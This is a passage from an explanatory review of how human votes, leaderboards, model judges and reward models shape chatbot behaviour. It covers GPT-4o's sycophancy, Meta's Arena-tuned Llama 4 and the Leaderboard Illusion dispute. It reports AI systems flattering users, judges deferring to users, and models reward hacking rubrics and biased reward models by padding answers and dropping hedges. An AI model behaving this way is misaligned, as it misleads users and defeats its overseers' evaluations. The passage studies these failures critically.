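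The live chat is the most realistic of the three experiments, but nobody knows who was at fault in those real conflicts, and some participants may have been in the right. The imagined conflicts can be judged against the forum's verdict, though that reflects the opinions of Reddit users. The experiments also had no neutral condition, so part of each difference could be because critical replies made people more apologetic. The researchers had considered a neutral condition, but found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

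Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes an experiment in which Hall and Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default settings. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The default model had much the same effect as the validating one. Feeling that one has learned is still a user's rating, so this doesn't prove that the challenging chatbot gave better advice. It does show that a developer's choice of chatbot would depend on whether they asked users what they had learned or what they liked.

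Return visits have a similar weakness as a measure of usefulness. OpenAI and researchers at MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Either way, a rise in daily use does not show that people are better off. The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't account for most of what happened that year. A list of cases also can't show how many crises would have occurred anyway.

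### Lower scores and new release tests

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give its testers' impressions more weight, and let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to focus more on users' long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

OpenAI went further with GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. It scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the scores in the training reward to discourage it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of conversations fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the reasoning version. In early trials with real users, the standard model gave sycophantic answers less often than GPT-4o did, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

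This is good evidence of a large fall in the behaviour OpenAI measured. But a sycophancy score is also a proxy, and a model trained against it may learn to avoid only the flattery the scorer recognises. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, accepts that subtler flattery is a big improvement in the short term but argues that penalising one visible fault will not work in the long run. Complaints exposed HH, but people will stop complaining about flattery if they stop noticing it.

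Tests by other researchers show that models now differ widely in how often they give undeserved agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, messages designed to invite it. The best model gave in to 0.18% of them and the worst to 47.88%, so a developer can nearly eliminate this behaviour, at least on such a test. On average, the models gave in to 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it.

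Placing a short profile of the user before the message raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. OpenAI had suspected in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. The new result makes a broad effect more likely, though the users and their profiles were invented. Simple instructions may help. Lee reports that in a Georgia Tech simulation, telling a chatbot not to merely agree cut the answers that went along with delusions by 73.8%.

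OpenAI has also widened its release tests. In October 2025, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot. The company had consulted more than 170 mental health experts, and it reported 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of its standards in conversations about distress. Before releasing the later model described in *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, it took real conversations with identifying details removed, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and automatically labelled the results. This check covers safety in general, but it could catch a change in the model's manner that invented test questions miss, and it doesn't depend on whether users liked the answers.

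Users' reactions still shape the product. GPT-5 launched with a component that chooses which model answers each message, and OpenAI trains it partly on which answers people prefer and when they switch models. Some users disliked the less flattering GPT-5, saying it was colder and they had lost a friend. OpenAI now lets customers choose a personality, such as "candid" or "friendly", so people who want more warmth can have it without changing the default for everyone else.

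The commercial pressure has also continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told all employees that the safer version was not connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. His message linked to a list of goals, including a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

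## Llama 4 and the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

Chatbot Arena publicly ranks models by user preference, whereas only OpenAI could see how users rated each version of GPT-4o. A high place on Chatbot Arena is therefore also good advertising. In April 2025, the same month OpenAI released and withdrew its flattering update, Meta took second place with a model it had tuned for conversation, but the version it released to the public ranked far lower.

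### How votes become ratings

Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare answers from two unnamed models chosen by the site. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), they can continue the conversation before they vote for either answer, call a tie or mark both as bad.

Simply counting wins would be unfair to models that often met strong opponents. The researchers who ran the site, most of them at Berkeley, therefore used the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. As Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena*, it gives each model a strength and makes the chance of winning depend only on the gap between two strengths. With ratings R on the site's scale, the formula is

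P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A is rated 1,400 and B 1,200, the exponent is −0.5. Since 10^−0.5 is about 0.32, A should win 1/1.32, or about 76%, of their match-ups that don't end in a tie. A program looks for the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. It can compare two models that have never faced each other by using the opponents they have in common. Each rating has a margin of error, and a model's rank is one plus the number of rivals whose whole range lies above its own.

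The formula describes each model with one number, but a model can be good at programming and poor at poetry, so its rating depends on what visitors ask. Chiang and colleagues expected most visitors to be hobbyists and researchers, who may want different things from a chatbot than other people do.

### The version that came second

Meta advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena" in its announcement of Llama 4 Maverick, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. Chatbot Arena's operators then called the site LMArena. Only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Although Meta had called the version experimental, many people assumed it was the model they could download. They soon noticed that the downloadable model didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers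 they had seen on the leaderboard.

On 8 April the operators published the questions, answers and votes from more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. Their statement, quoted by Willison, said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They promised to change their policies and added the released version to the site. It entered in 32nd place, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Feed Bagel's *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the models above it.

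In the published battles, the experimental version gave long, detailed, heavily formatted answers. In an example from the data company Surge AI, someone asks what time it is and the model replies with bold type, emojis and a bulleted list of options, but never gives the time.

Tuning the model was more like making the kind of film that Oscar voters like than like campaigning for a finished one, because tuning changes the work itself. Meta then released a different model. Some visitors may have had good reasons to prefer a livelier chatbot, but customers could learn very little from the score of 1,417 about the model Meta was offering.

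### Picking the best of 27 private versions

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site's rules favoured a few large companies. They combined data on about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its rivals.

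The site let developers test unreleased models under code names. To find out who owned these models, the researchers ran a script that collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked each model who had made it. The site automatically discards votes from such conversations. The researchers traced 27 code-named models to Meta, 10 to Google and none to a university. This method can credit a model to the wrong company, because other companies build models on Llama, and one Nvidia model's answer contained the name "Llama Nemotron". But the site's operators did not dispute the count of 27 in their published reply.

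A developer could look at the scores of all its versions and publish only the best score. The gain depends on how much the versions differ. Suppose first that they are identical, so their scores differ only by chance. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average and the best of 27 about 2. Singh and colleagues calculate that a rating based on n votes between evenly matched models has a standard deviation of about 347/√n points, which is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. Publishing the highest score from 27 identical versions would therefore add about 13 points.

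Real versions differ because developers train them differently. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 6.3, their measured ratings will have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or about 21 points.

| Versions tested | Lead of the best over the average, in standard deviations | Lead if the versions are identical | Lead if true ratings vary by 20 points |
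|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 points | 32 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 points | 42 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 points | 47 points |

Only about a tenth of the lead in the last column is luck, by the same rule used to divide the winning score in the hundred-entrant contest. The rest is real, meaning that voters would keep preferring the chosen version.

This explains much of the argument that followed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions in its main text, but about 100 points from testing 10 in a summary box. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these numbers came from a simulation whose spread Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. By LMArena's own analysis, 50 tests with 3,000 votes add only about 11 points, and this gain disappears as new votes arrive. LMArena counted only the gain from luck,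 and its 11 points are close to the 14 in the table. Singh and colleagues also counted real differences between versions, which new votes do not remove.

LMArena argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that a good test should help developers find their best one. That defence is fair if "better" means more popular with voters. But a developer that chooses among 27 versions by their votes will favour charm as well as accuracy, and it has an advantage over a developer that can afford to build only one.

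Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error, about 20 points each way, overlap. Chance would often produce a gap of 17 points, so it doesn't show that the ratings are faulty, but it does show that a developer who can hide the lower of two scores benefits from the noise. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model were 38 points apart, with nine models between them.

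The two sides also disagreed about whether the rules were fair. LMArena said it had published its testing policy in March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had run nine tests for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. At least some of those nine were the study's own experiments. Singh and colleagues say they learned only after contacting the operators in November 2024 that companies were testing several versions at once. If other small developers did not know either, the policy favoured those who did, even though any developer could use it.

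LMArena promised to state that every developer may test several versions. If a developer tests more than 10 in parallel, the site will mark the released model's score as provisional until the model receives 2,000 new votes. The new votes correct for a lucky score, but the developer still benefits from choosing among versions that really differ. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to set a strict limit, such as three versions at a time, and to publish every score, but it continued to publish results only for public models. It later celebrated more than 300 pre-release tests, alongside more than 400 public models.

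### Unequal access to visitors' questions

Developers can also learn from battles what visitors ask. Companies that run their models on their own servers see every question sent to those models, while a developer whose model runs elsewhere can request only 20% of the data involving it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%.

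LMArena objected that open models had 40.9% of the battles. The disagreement is mostly about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues counted "open-weight" models, such as Llama, separately and put their share at 29.7%. Adding that to the share of fully open models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. On the busiest days in the researchers' sample, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka. These figures are rough because their script collected only 100 to 200 battles a day. LMArena said that it shows the best models more often to make the site more pleasant to use.

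To see whether such data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small model, replacing some of the usual training examples with data from the site. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from visitors, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of training data from the site | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
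| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but the general knowledge score did not improve, so the copies had learned something specific to this kind of question. LMArena pointed out that no person had voted in the experiment. The researchers had relied on earlier evidence, from models in general, that ArenaHard ranks models almost exactly as the site does, but the match could be weaker for a model trained on the site's own data. The experiment makes an advantage on the real leaderboard likely but doesn't show how large it would be. Repeated questions would help a model trained on the site's data, and 7.3% of the questions Cohere received in December 2024 came back word for word in January.

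Removing models can also distort the ranking. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although the site listed only 47 as retired. They simulated a contest among four models in which the questions changed halfway through. Withdrawing one model at that point changed the final order, because that model's rating still reflected the old questions. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

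### Adjusting the ratings for style

The operators had known for some time that presentation affected votes. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the research group then running the site, asked why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low. The group attributed this partly to length and formatting, and the ranking changed when they adjusted for both.

The adjustment adds differences in style to the Bradley-Terry formula. The program estimates how many rating points a longer answer or more headings are worth, along with each model's strength. Suppose one model leads another by 50 points and usually writes longer answers. If the program estimates from all the votes that the extra length is worth 40 points to any model, the adjusted lead is 10.

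With this adjustment, the experimental Maverick fell from second to fifth, according to The Decoder (2025). The released version ranked 32nd, so length and formatting probably explain only part of the difference between the two. Voters may have responded to the jokes and enthusiasm, which the adjustment didn't account for, or the experimental version may have given better answers.

The adjustment can also remove credit for real quality. A numbered list makes installation instructions easier to follow, and an answer may be longer because it covers an exception the shorter one missed. If models that know more also tend to write more, the adjustment will attribute some of the advantage of their knowledge to length and subtract it. The votes alone aren't enough to determine how much of the subtracted advantage came from quality.

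In 2025 the operators extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) acknowledge in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* that their analysis is observational, and that a positive tone may go together with better answers. To separate the two, the site could run an experiment that shows different visitors the same answer in a plain or a decorated style, much as Huber and colleagues put different names on one finance paper. Even then, developers who wanted to win the adjusted ranking could use a feature of style that nobody had measured.

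### Whether voters notice mistakes

Surge AI analysed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, voters preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches, while the rectangular pan has an area of 117. Surge AI says voters skim for two seconds and reward length, bold type and emojis over accuracy.

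Surge AI sells human rating services to AI developers, so it stands to gain if they stop trusting unpaid volunteers. It gives no evidence for the two-second figure and does not explain how it chose the 500 votes or who checked them. Two people choosing between two answers by coin toss would disagree half the time, so 52% disagreement implies that the votes matched Surge AI's own opinion about as often as chance would.

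An earlier check by Chiang and colleagues was much more favourable. Berkeley graduate students re-judged a sample of battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models, spending three to five minutes on each and checking facts online. Visitors agreed with the students 73% to 83% of the time, and the students agreed with one another 79% to 90% of the time. But GPT-4-Turbo was clearly stronger than its opponents, which made the choice easier. Agreement would probably be lower among the closely matched models at the top of the leaderboard, which are the ones whose order people care about.

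Even in these easy cases, Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Visitors preferred GPT-4-Turbo to the weaker Llama 2 model 81% of the time, and the students preferred it 87% to 89% of the time. Random voting mistakes narrow the gaps between ratings without changing the order. But if the mistakes mostly favour one style of answer, models that write in that style move up, and collecting more votes won't correct the ranking.

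### The leaderboard in November 2026

The operators have since turned the project into a company, and the site is now called Arena. It has separate rankings for tasks such as web development, video and work by AI agents. The Chinese technology site ITHome reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the general ranking for 16 to 22 November 2026 with 1,527 points, followed by two other Gemini 4 models and then Meta's Muse Wonder in fourth place.

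The leading models are now very close. Only 26 points separate first place from tenth, so by the Bradley-Terry formula Gemini 4 Carbon would win about 54% of its battles with the tenth model. Only two points separated seventh place from tenth. In early September, the two leading models had margins of error of five and four points even after 27,189 and 72,099 votes, according to ITHome's earlier report. A small advantage from style or private testing can therefore move a model several places. In the November ranking, an extra 13 points, the gain from choosing the luckiest of 27 identical versions, would have lifted the tenth model to third.

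### Judging AI against paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) also relies on people's opinions, but its judges compare an AI system's work with work a professional was paid to produce. It contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours. The AI agent gets the client's original brief and files, and three evaluators decide by majority vote whether a "reasonable client" would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

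This standard makes it harder to succeed by charming the evaluators, who have the brief and a finished example and must explain their decision in writing. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private, so developers can't study the questions as they can on Chatbot Arena.

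The two tests can give very different results for the same models. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and its much newer Claude Fable 5.2 were tied at 1,503 points on Arena's general ranking. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Opus 4.6 had completed 4.17% of projects, while Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Some of this gap may come from the software the agents worked with. But most visitors to a chat site ask questions that both models can answer well, so their votes are weak evidence of which one could finish a week's work.

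The Remote Labor Index also has weaknesses. Its evaluators know which work came from an AI system, whereas Chatbot Arena hides the models' names. The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but that may mean little. The best agent in the original study succeeded on only 2.5% of projects, and two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time.

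The time limit may become a larger problem as agents improve. Evaluators had up to 20 minutes for each project and used 11.4 on average. That was probably enough in 2025, when agents often handed in corrupted files or an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. A more capable agent may hand in a complete, polished building plan with one wrong measurement. The evaluators would then be in much the same position as the judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment, who had three minutes to check an answer against a long text. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

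## Model judges and persuasive answers

People who check work as carefully as the Remote Labor Index evaluators are too slow to score every answer a model produces in training. A model judge can compare two chatbot answers for about a tenth of a cent.

Researchers test whether a model judge can stand in for people by giving it pairs of answers that people have already compared and counting how often it reaches the same verdict. Some of that agreement is due to chance, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for. Kappa is (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for guessing. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five models on 400 pairs from a standard set of questions called MT-Bench. The best setup agreed with people 71% of the time. Chance would have produced 36% agreement, so kappa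 was 0.55.

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, but Soumik's judges agreed with people only 58% to 66% of the time when given simple instructions. Ties probably explain much of the difference. People rated 97 of the 400 pairs as ties and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated only 12 as ties, so at least 85 of its 136 disagreements were over pairs that people had found equally good.

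### Length, position and formatting

Model judges from 2023 and 2024 had preferences unrelated to quality. According to summaries by Soumik and in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Zheng, Wang and colleagues found that a verdict could depend on which answer came first. Saito and colleagues found that judges favoured longer answers, and Panickssery and colleagues found that they favoured their own writing.

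To see whether these biases persist, Soumik made pairs of answers that deserved a tie. In some, both answers had the same content, but only one had headings, bold type and bullet points. In others, one answer was short and the other was a padded version that added no facts. The table gives the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer answer minus the share for the other, so an unbiased judge would score 0.

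| Judge | Formatted over plain | Padded over short |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik and a volunteer also compared 30 of the formatted pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. Two people are a small sample, and they agreed on only about half of the pairs. The preference for length is partly reasonable, since a longer answer can be more complete. When Soumik cut full answers to 40% of their length, all five model judges usually preferred the full versions.

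Position hardly mattered when the two answers were identical, but that test is easy because there is nothing to weigh. Soumik ran each judge twice on the real pairs from MT-Bench, with the order reversed the second time, and recorded a tie if its verdicts conflicted. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ties rose from 12 to 54, so the order, or random variation between runs, affected about a tenth of its verdicts.

The evidence on self-preference is mixed. Soumik found no consistent tendency for judges to favour their own family of models, but *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges of images and text favoured their own output, as well as longer answers and answers in certain positions. Soumik reports that *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found no strong link between self-preference and capability, so more capable judges may also favour their own output. Soumik ran the main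 tests in the spring of 2025, so they are weak evidence about the newest models.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Can You Trick the Grader?* that model judges gave wrong mathematical solutions higher scores when the solutions included persuasive wording that had no bearing on correctness.

### Fifteen cases that divided real judges

Many contests, unlike math problems, have no answer key. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested model judges on hard legal questions from 15 appeal cases, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. In every case, at least one of the real judges had dissented. Four models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of each case. In each trial, a judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, each written by a different model, and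 chose a winner. There were about 24,000 trials and 20 judges, counting the same model at two reasoning levels as two judges.

Nobody could mark the decisions right or wrong, so Suttle and Lillis measured how much they depended on who was arguing. Each advocate appeared on a random side of each case. If a judge ignored the arguments, every advocate would win about half the time, however good or bad it was. For each pair of advocates, the judge's persuadability is

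p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of trials between them. If one wins 75 trials out of 100, p is 0.25, which is the distance between its win rate and 50%.

Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the judges scored between 0.08 and 0.20, so the stronger advocate typically won 58% to 70% of the time. These averages are slightly too high because the formula ignores which advocate is ahead. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge that ignored the arguments would still score about 0.04 by chance. For the most unequal pair, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. The highest rate came with DeepSeek's chat model as judge, for the strongest advocate against the weakest, averaged over both sides of the cases.

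A low score can mean that a judge reaches its own decision, or that it can't tell strong arguments from weak ones and decides more or less at random. To separate these explanations, Suttle and Lillis first had each judge decide the cases without any arguments, then showed it a single argument for the side it had rejected. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average score in the main experiment, but it changed its decision 82% of the time after one opposing argument. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed theirs at most 19% of the time, so their fairly low scores probably reflect decisions of their own.

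The same test showed a form of sycophancy. With its larger reasoning budget, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision 11% of the time when it saw only the facts and the opposing argument, but 55% of the time when the argument came from a user replying to its earlier decision. This weakness matters less in a courtroom arrangement than in a conversation, because a judge that hears two advocates has no single user to agree with.

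Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. Some of these changes were random. Gemini 3.1 Pro with less reasoning gave its usual answer 89% of the time when given no arguments, so two runs of the same question would differ at least 11% of the time, and reversing the order changed its decisions no more often than that. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more reasoning, the same calculation predicts that two runs would differ 3% to 6% of the time, but reversing the order changed 18% of its decisions. Repeating each trial in the original order would have measured the randomness better, since a case may be closer once both sides have argued it.

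### Legal content or rhetorical form

An advocate can win by raising a good point the judge would have missed, or by expressing the same point better. To tell these apart, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case in half the trials. If weak advocates lose because they overlook good points, the summary should help them catch up.

The summary helped a little. Persuadability was lower with it for 14 of the 20 judges, but the difference was not statistically significant for any of them. The researchers then had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against itself, with and without the summary. Across four judges, the version with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51% to 68%. If the match-ups were independent, this would happen by luck only once in 256 tries, but they were not fully independent because the judges read arguments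 from the same advocates.

Suttle and Lillis also found that most judges were more persuadable on American cases than on Irish ones. Models probably know more American law, so they may be responding to legal substance they recognise. But the researchers had also considered the opposite prediction, that a judge who knows the law well would be harder to sway. Five cases from each country are also too few to rule out that the difference came from the particular cases chosen.

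They conclude that content plays some part, but they cannot say how much compared with form. Large gaps remained between advocates who had all seen the real arguments, which suggests that choosing and presenting points mattered more than having access to them.

The number of points an advocate made had a small effect, and its direction depended on the judge. All four Qwen judges favoured the side that made more points, while both versions of Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer. Arguments that relied mainly on the wording of the law won more often than those that relied mainly on its purpose. This may reflect the strength of the case rather than the choice of tactics, because an advocate with the text against it largely has to argue from purpose. The argument labels are also rough, since the model that assigned them agreed with the researchers' label for the main argument in only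 half of a sample of 50.

For comparison with the model judges, two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and picked the one more likely to persuade a court. Both rated GPT-5.1 the most persuasive advocate, as the model judges did. The model judges consistently ranked GPT-4o last, but one graduate put Gemini 3 Pro last and the other put Claude Sonnet 4.5 last. The models may therefore respond to something that lawyers don't value, but the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, slightly more than the 90 expected by chance. They also weren't experienced judges, and they compared arguments without deciding any cases. The study can't show whether human judges would have been harder to persuade.

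### Training on a biased judge's verdicts

A model trained on a biased judge's verdicts learns the bias, often in a stronger form. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) notes that reward models turn a mild bias in their training data towards long answers into a strong link between length and reward.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the top model on a standard ranking. The oldest gave long answers higher scores. Several newer ones sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one, apparently because their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias toward length. All five also penalized expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Even on questions that a reward model could answer correctly, it favored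 a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time.

The researchers then tried to remove some of these biases without retraining. A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, h, before calculating its score. They averaged these lists over answers that expressed doubt and over the same answers stated plainly, and took the difference between the averages as the direction, p, that represents doubt. The correction subtracts the part of h that lies along p:

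h′ = h − (p · h)p

where p has length 1. The score then no longer responds to doubt along that direction.

This reduced the biases about length and doubt, and for three of the models it also reduced a preference for answers in certain positions. In the oldest model, the correlation between length and reward on a set of new questions fell from 0.61 to 0.07. On a general test of reward models, average accuracy fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, after the corrections for length or position and did not change after the one for doubt. When the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to mathematical problems, the length correction raised accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Sycophancy was harder to correct, because reducing a reward model's preference for answers that agreed with mistaken users also reduced its preference for answers that agreed with users who were right.

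Removing one bias can also lead a model to exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty for long answers. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on a set of factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes. This is probably because hedges add length and reward models give them lower scores, so a model trained to be brief drops them first.

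Lamparth and colleagues also prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, even with perfect knowledge of their merit, cannot show whether the correction removed a bias or merely moved it. To find out, researchers have to examine the answers a model gives after training on the corrected scores, and check for other biases as well as the one corrected. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported information to do this. Their own earlier correction for length improved the chosen answers for four of the five reward models.

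### Training against written criteria

Many developers now replace a judge's overall impression with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. A model judge marks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share marked as met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model this way on medical and science questions. They used either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and checked the judge's decisions with a panel of three leading models.

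With the weak judge, the reward rose steeply while the panel's score soon levelled off. Early in the medical training, all three panel members rejected 39% of the criteria the weak judge newly marked as met, and 65% by the end. A typical error by the weak judge was crediting a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. With the stronger judge, the panel rejected between 15% and 21%, and the share did not grow.

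A stronger judge did not solve the problem, though. When the panel of three models compared medical answers from before and after training with the stronger judge, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions if it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. A rubric can list the facts an answer should include but not every possible error. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, so the model could gain more by adding material than it lost through errors and padding.

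No people compared these answers overall, so the panel may have had its own biases. But two other studies found similar patterns. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), an independent judge's score rose and then fell while the training score kept rising, much as Gao and colleagues had found with ordinary reward models. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training for medical consultations raised coverage by 5 points but cut appropriateness by 28. In dialogue and writing, however, outside judges preferred the trained model, so the damage depends on the subject.

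### What the remedies gain and cost

Soumik compared several ways of improving a judge without retraining it. The following rates of agreement with the human or reference verdict are averages of the published results for the five models. LLMBar is a set of answer pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing.

| Method | Runs per verdict | MT-Bench | LLMBar |
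|---|---|---|---|
| Simple instructions | 1 | 63.5% | 75.5% |
| Explicit criteria | 1 | 64.5% | 74.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1 | 65.7% | 80.1% |
| Swapped order | 2 | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| All three together | 2 | 68.2% | 70.9% |

Explicit criteria made little difference on average. Reasoning step by step was the safest choice and also weakened some judges' preference for formatting, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Swapping the order means judging each pair twice and produces more ties, so its effect depends on how often a tie is the right verdict. The extra ties helped on MT-Bench, where people called a quarter of the pairs a tie. On LLMBar, one answer is always better, so every extra tie counted as a mistake, although a tie does less harm there than picking the worse answer. No method reliably reduced the preference for length, and combining all three made GPT-4o, which had been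 almost neutral, favour padded answers by 0.28.

Giving the judge a reference answer helps most when a question has only one right answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on good answers and its accuracy on bad ones. Guessing scores 0.5. On factual questions, a reference answer raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919. On summaries, a judge that saw the original article scored 0.769. A judge that saw a reference summary instead scored 0.552, no better than one that saw neither. Many different summaries of an article can be good, so a mismatch with the reference is only weak evidence that a summary is bad.

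References can still help on open-ended questions. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), references raised the average agreement between pairs of judges from 76.6% to 81.4%, and weaker judges gained the most accuracy. But somebody has to supply the references, and judges don't always follow them. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and found that even strong judges often relied on their existing knowledge instead. This failure to follow instructions would also protect against a mistaken reference.

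A panel of different models should cancel out individual quirks, but only if its members make different mistakes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, when independent judges would almost never have been. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5, and that varying the model family or the style of the instructions did not remove the shared errors. Adding more judges soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.391, even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

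## Debate as a way to make persuasion serve the truth

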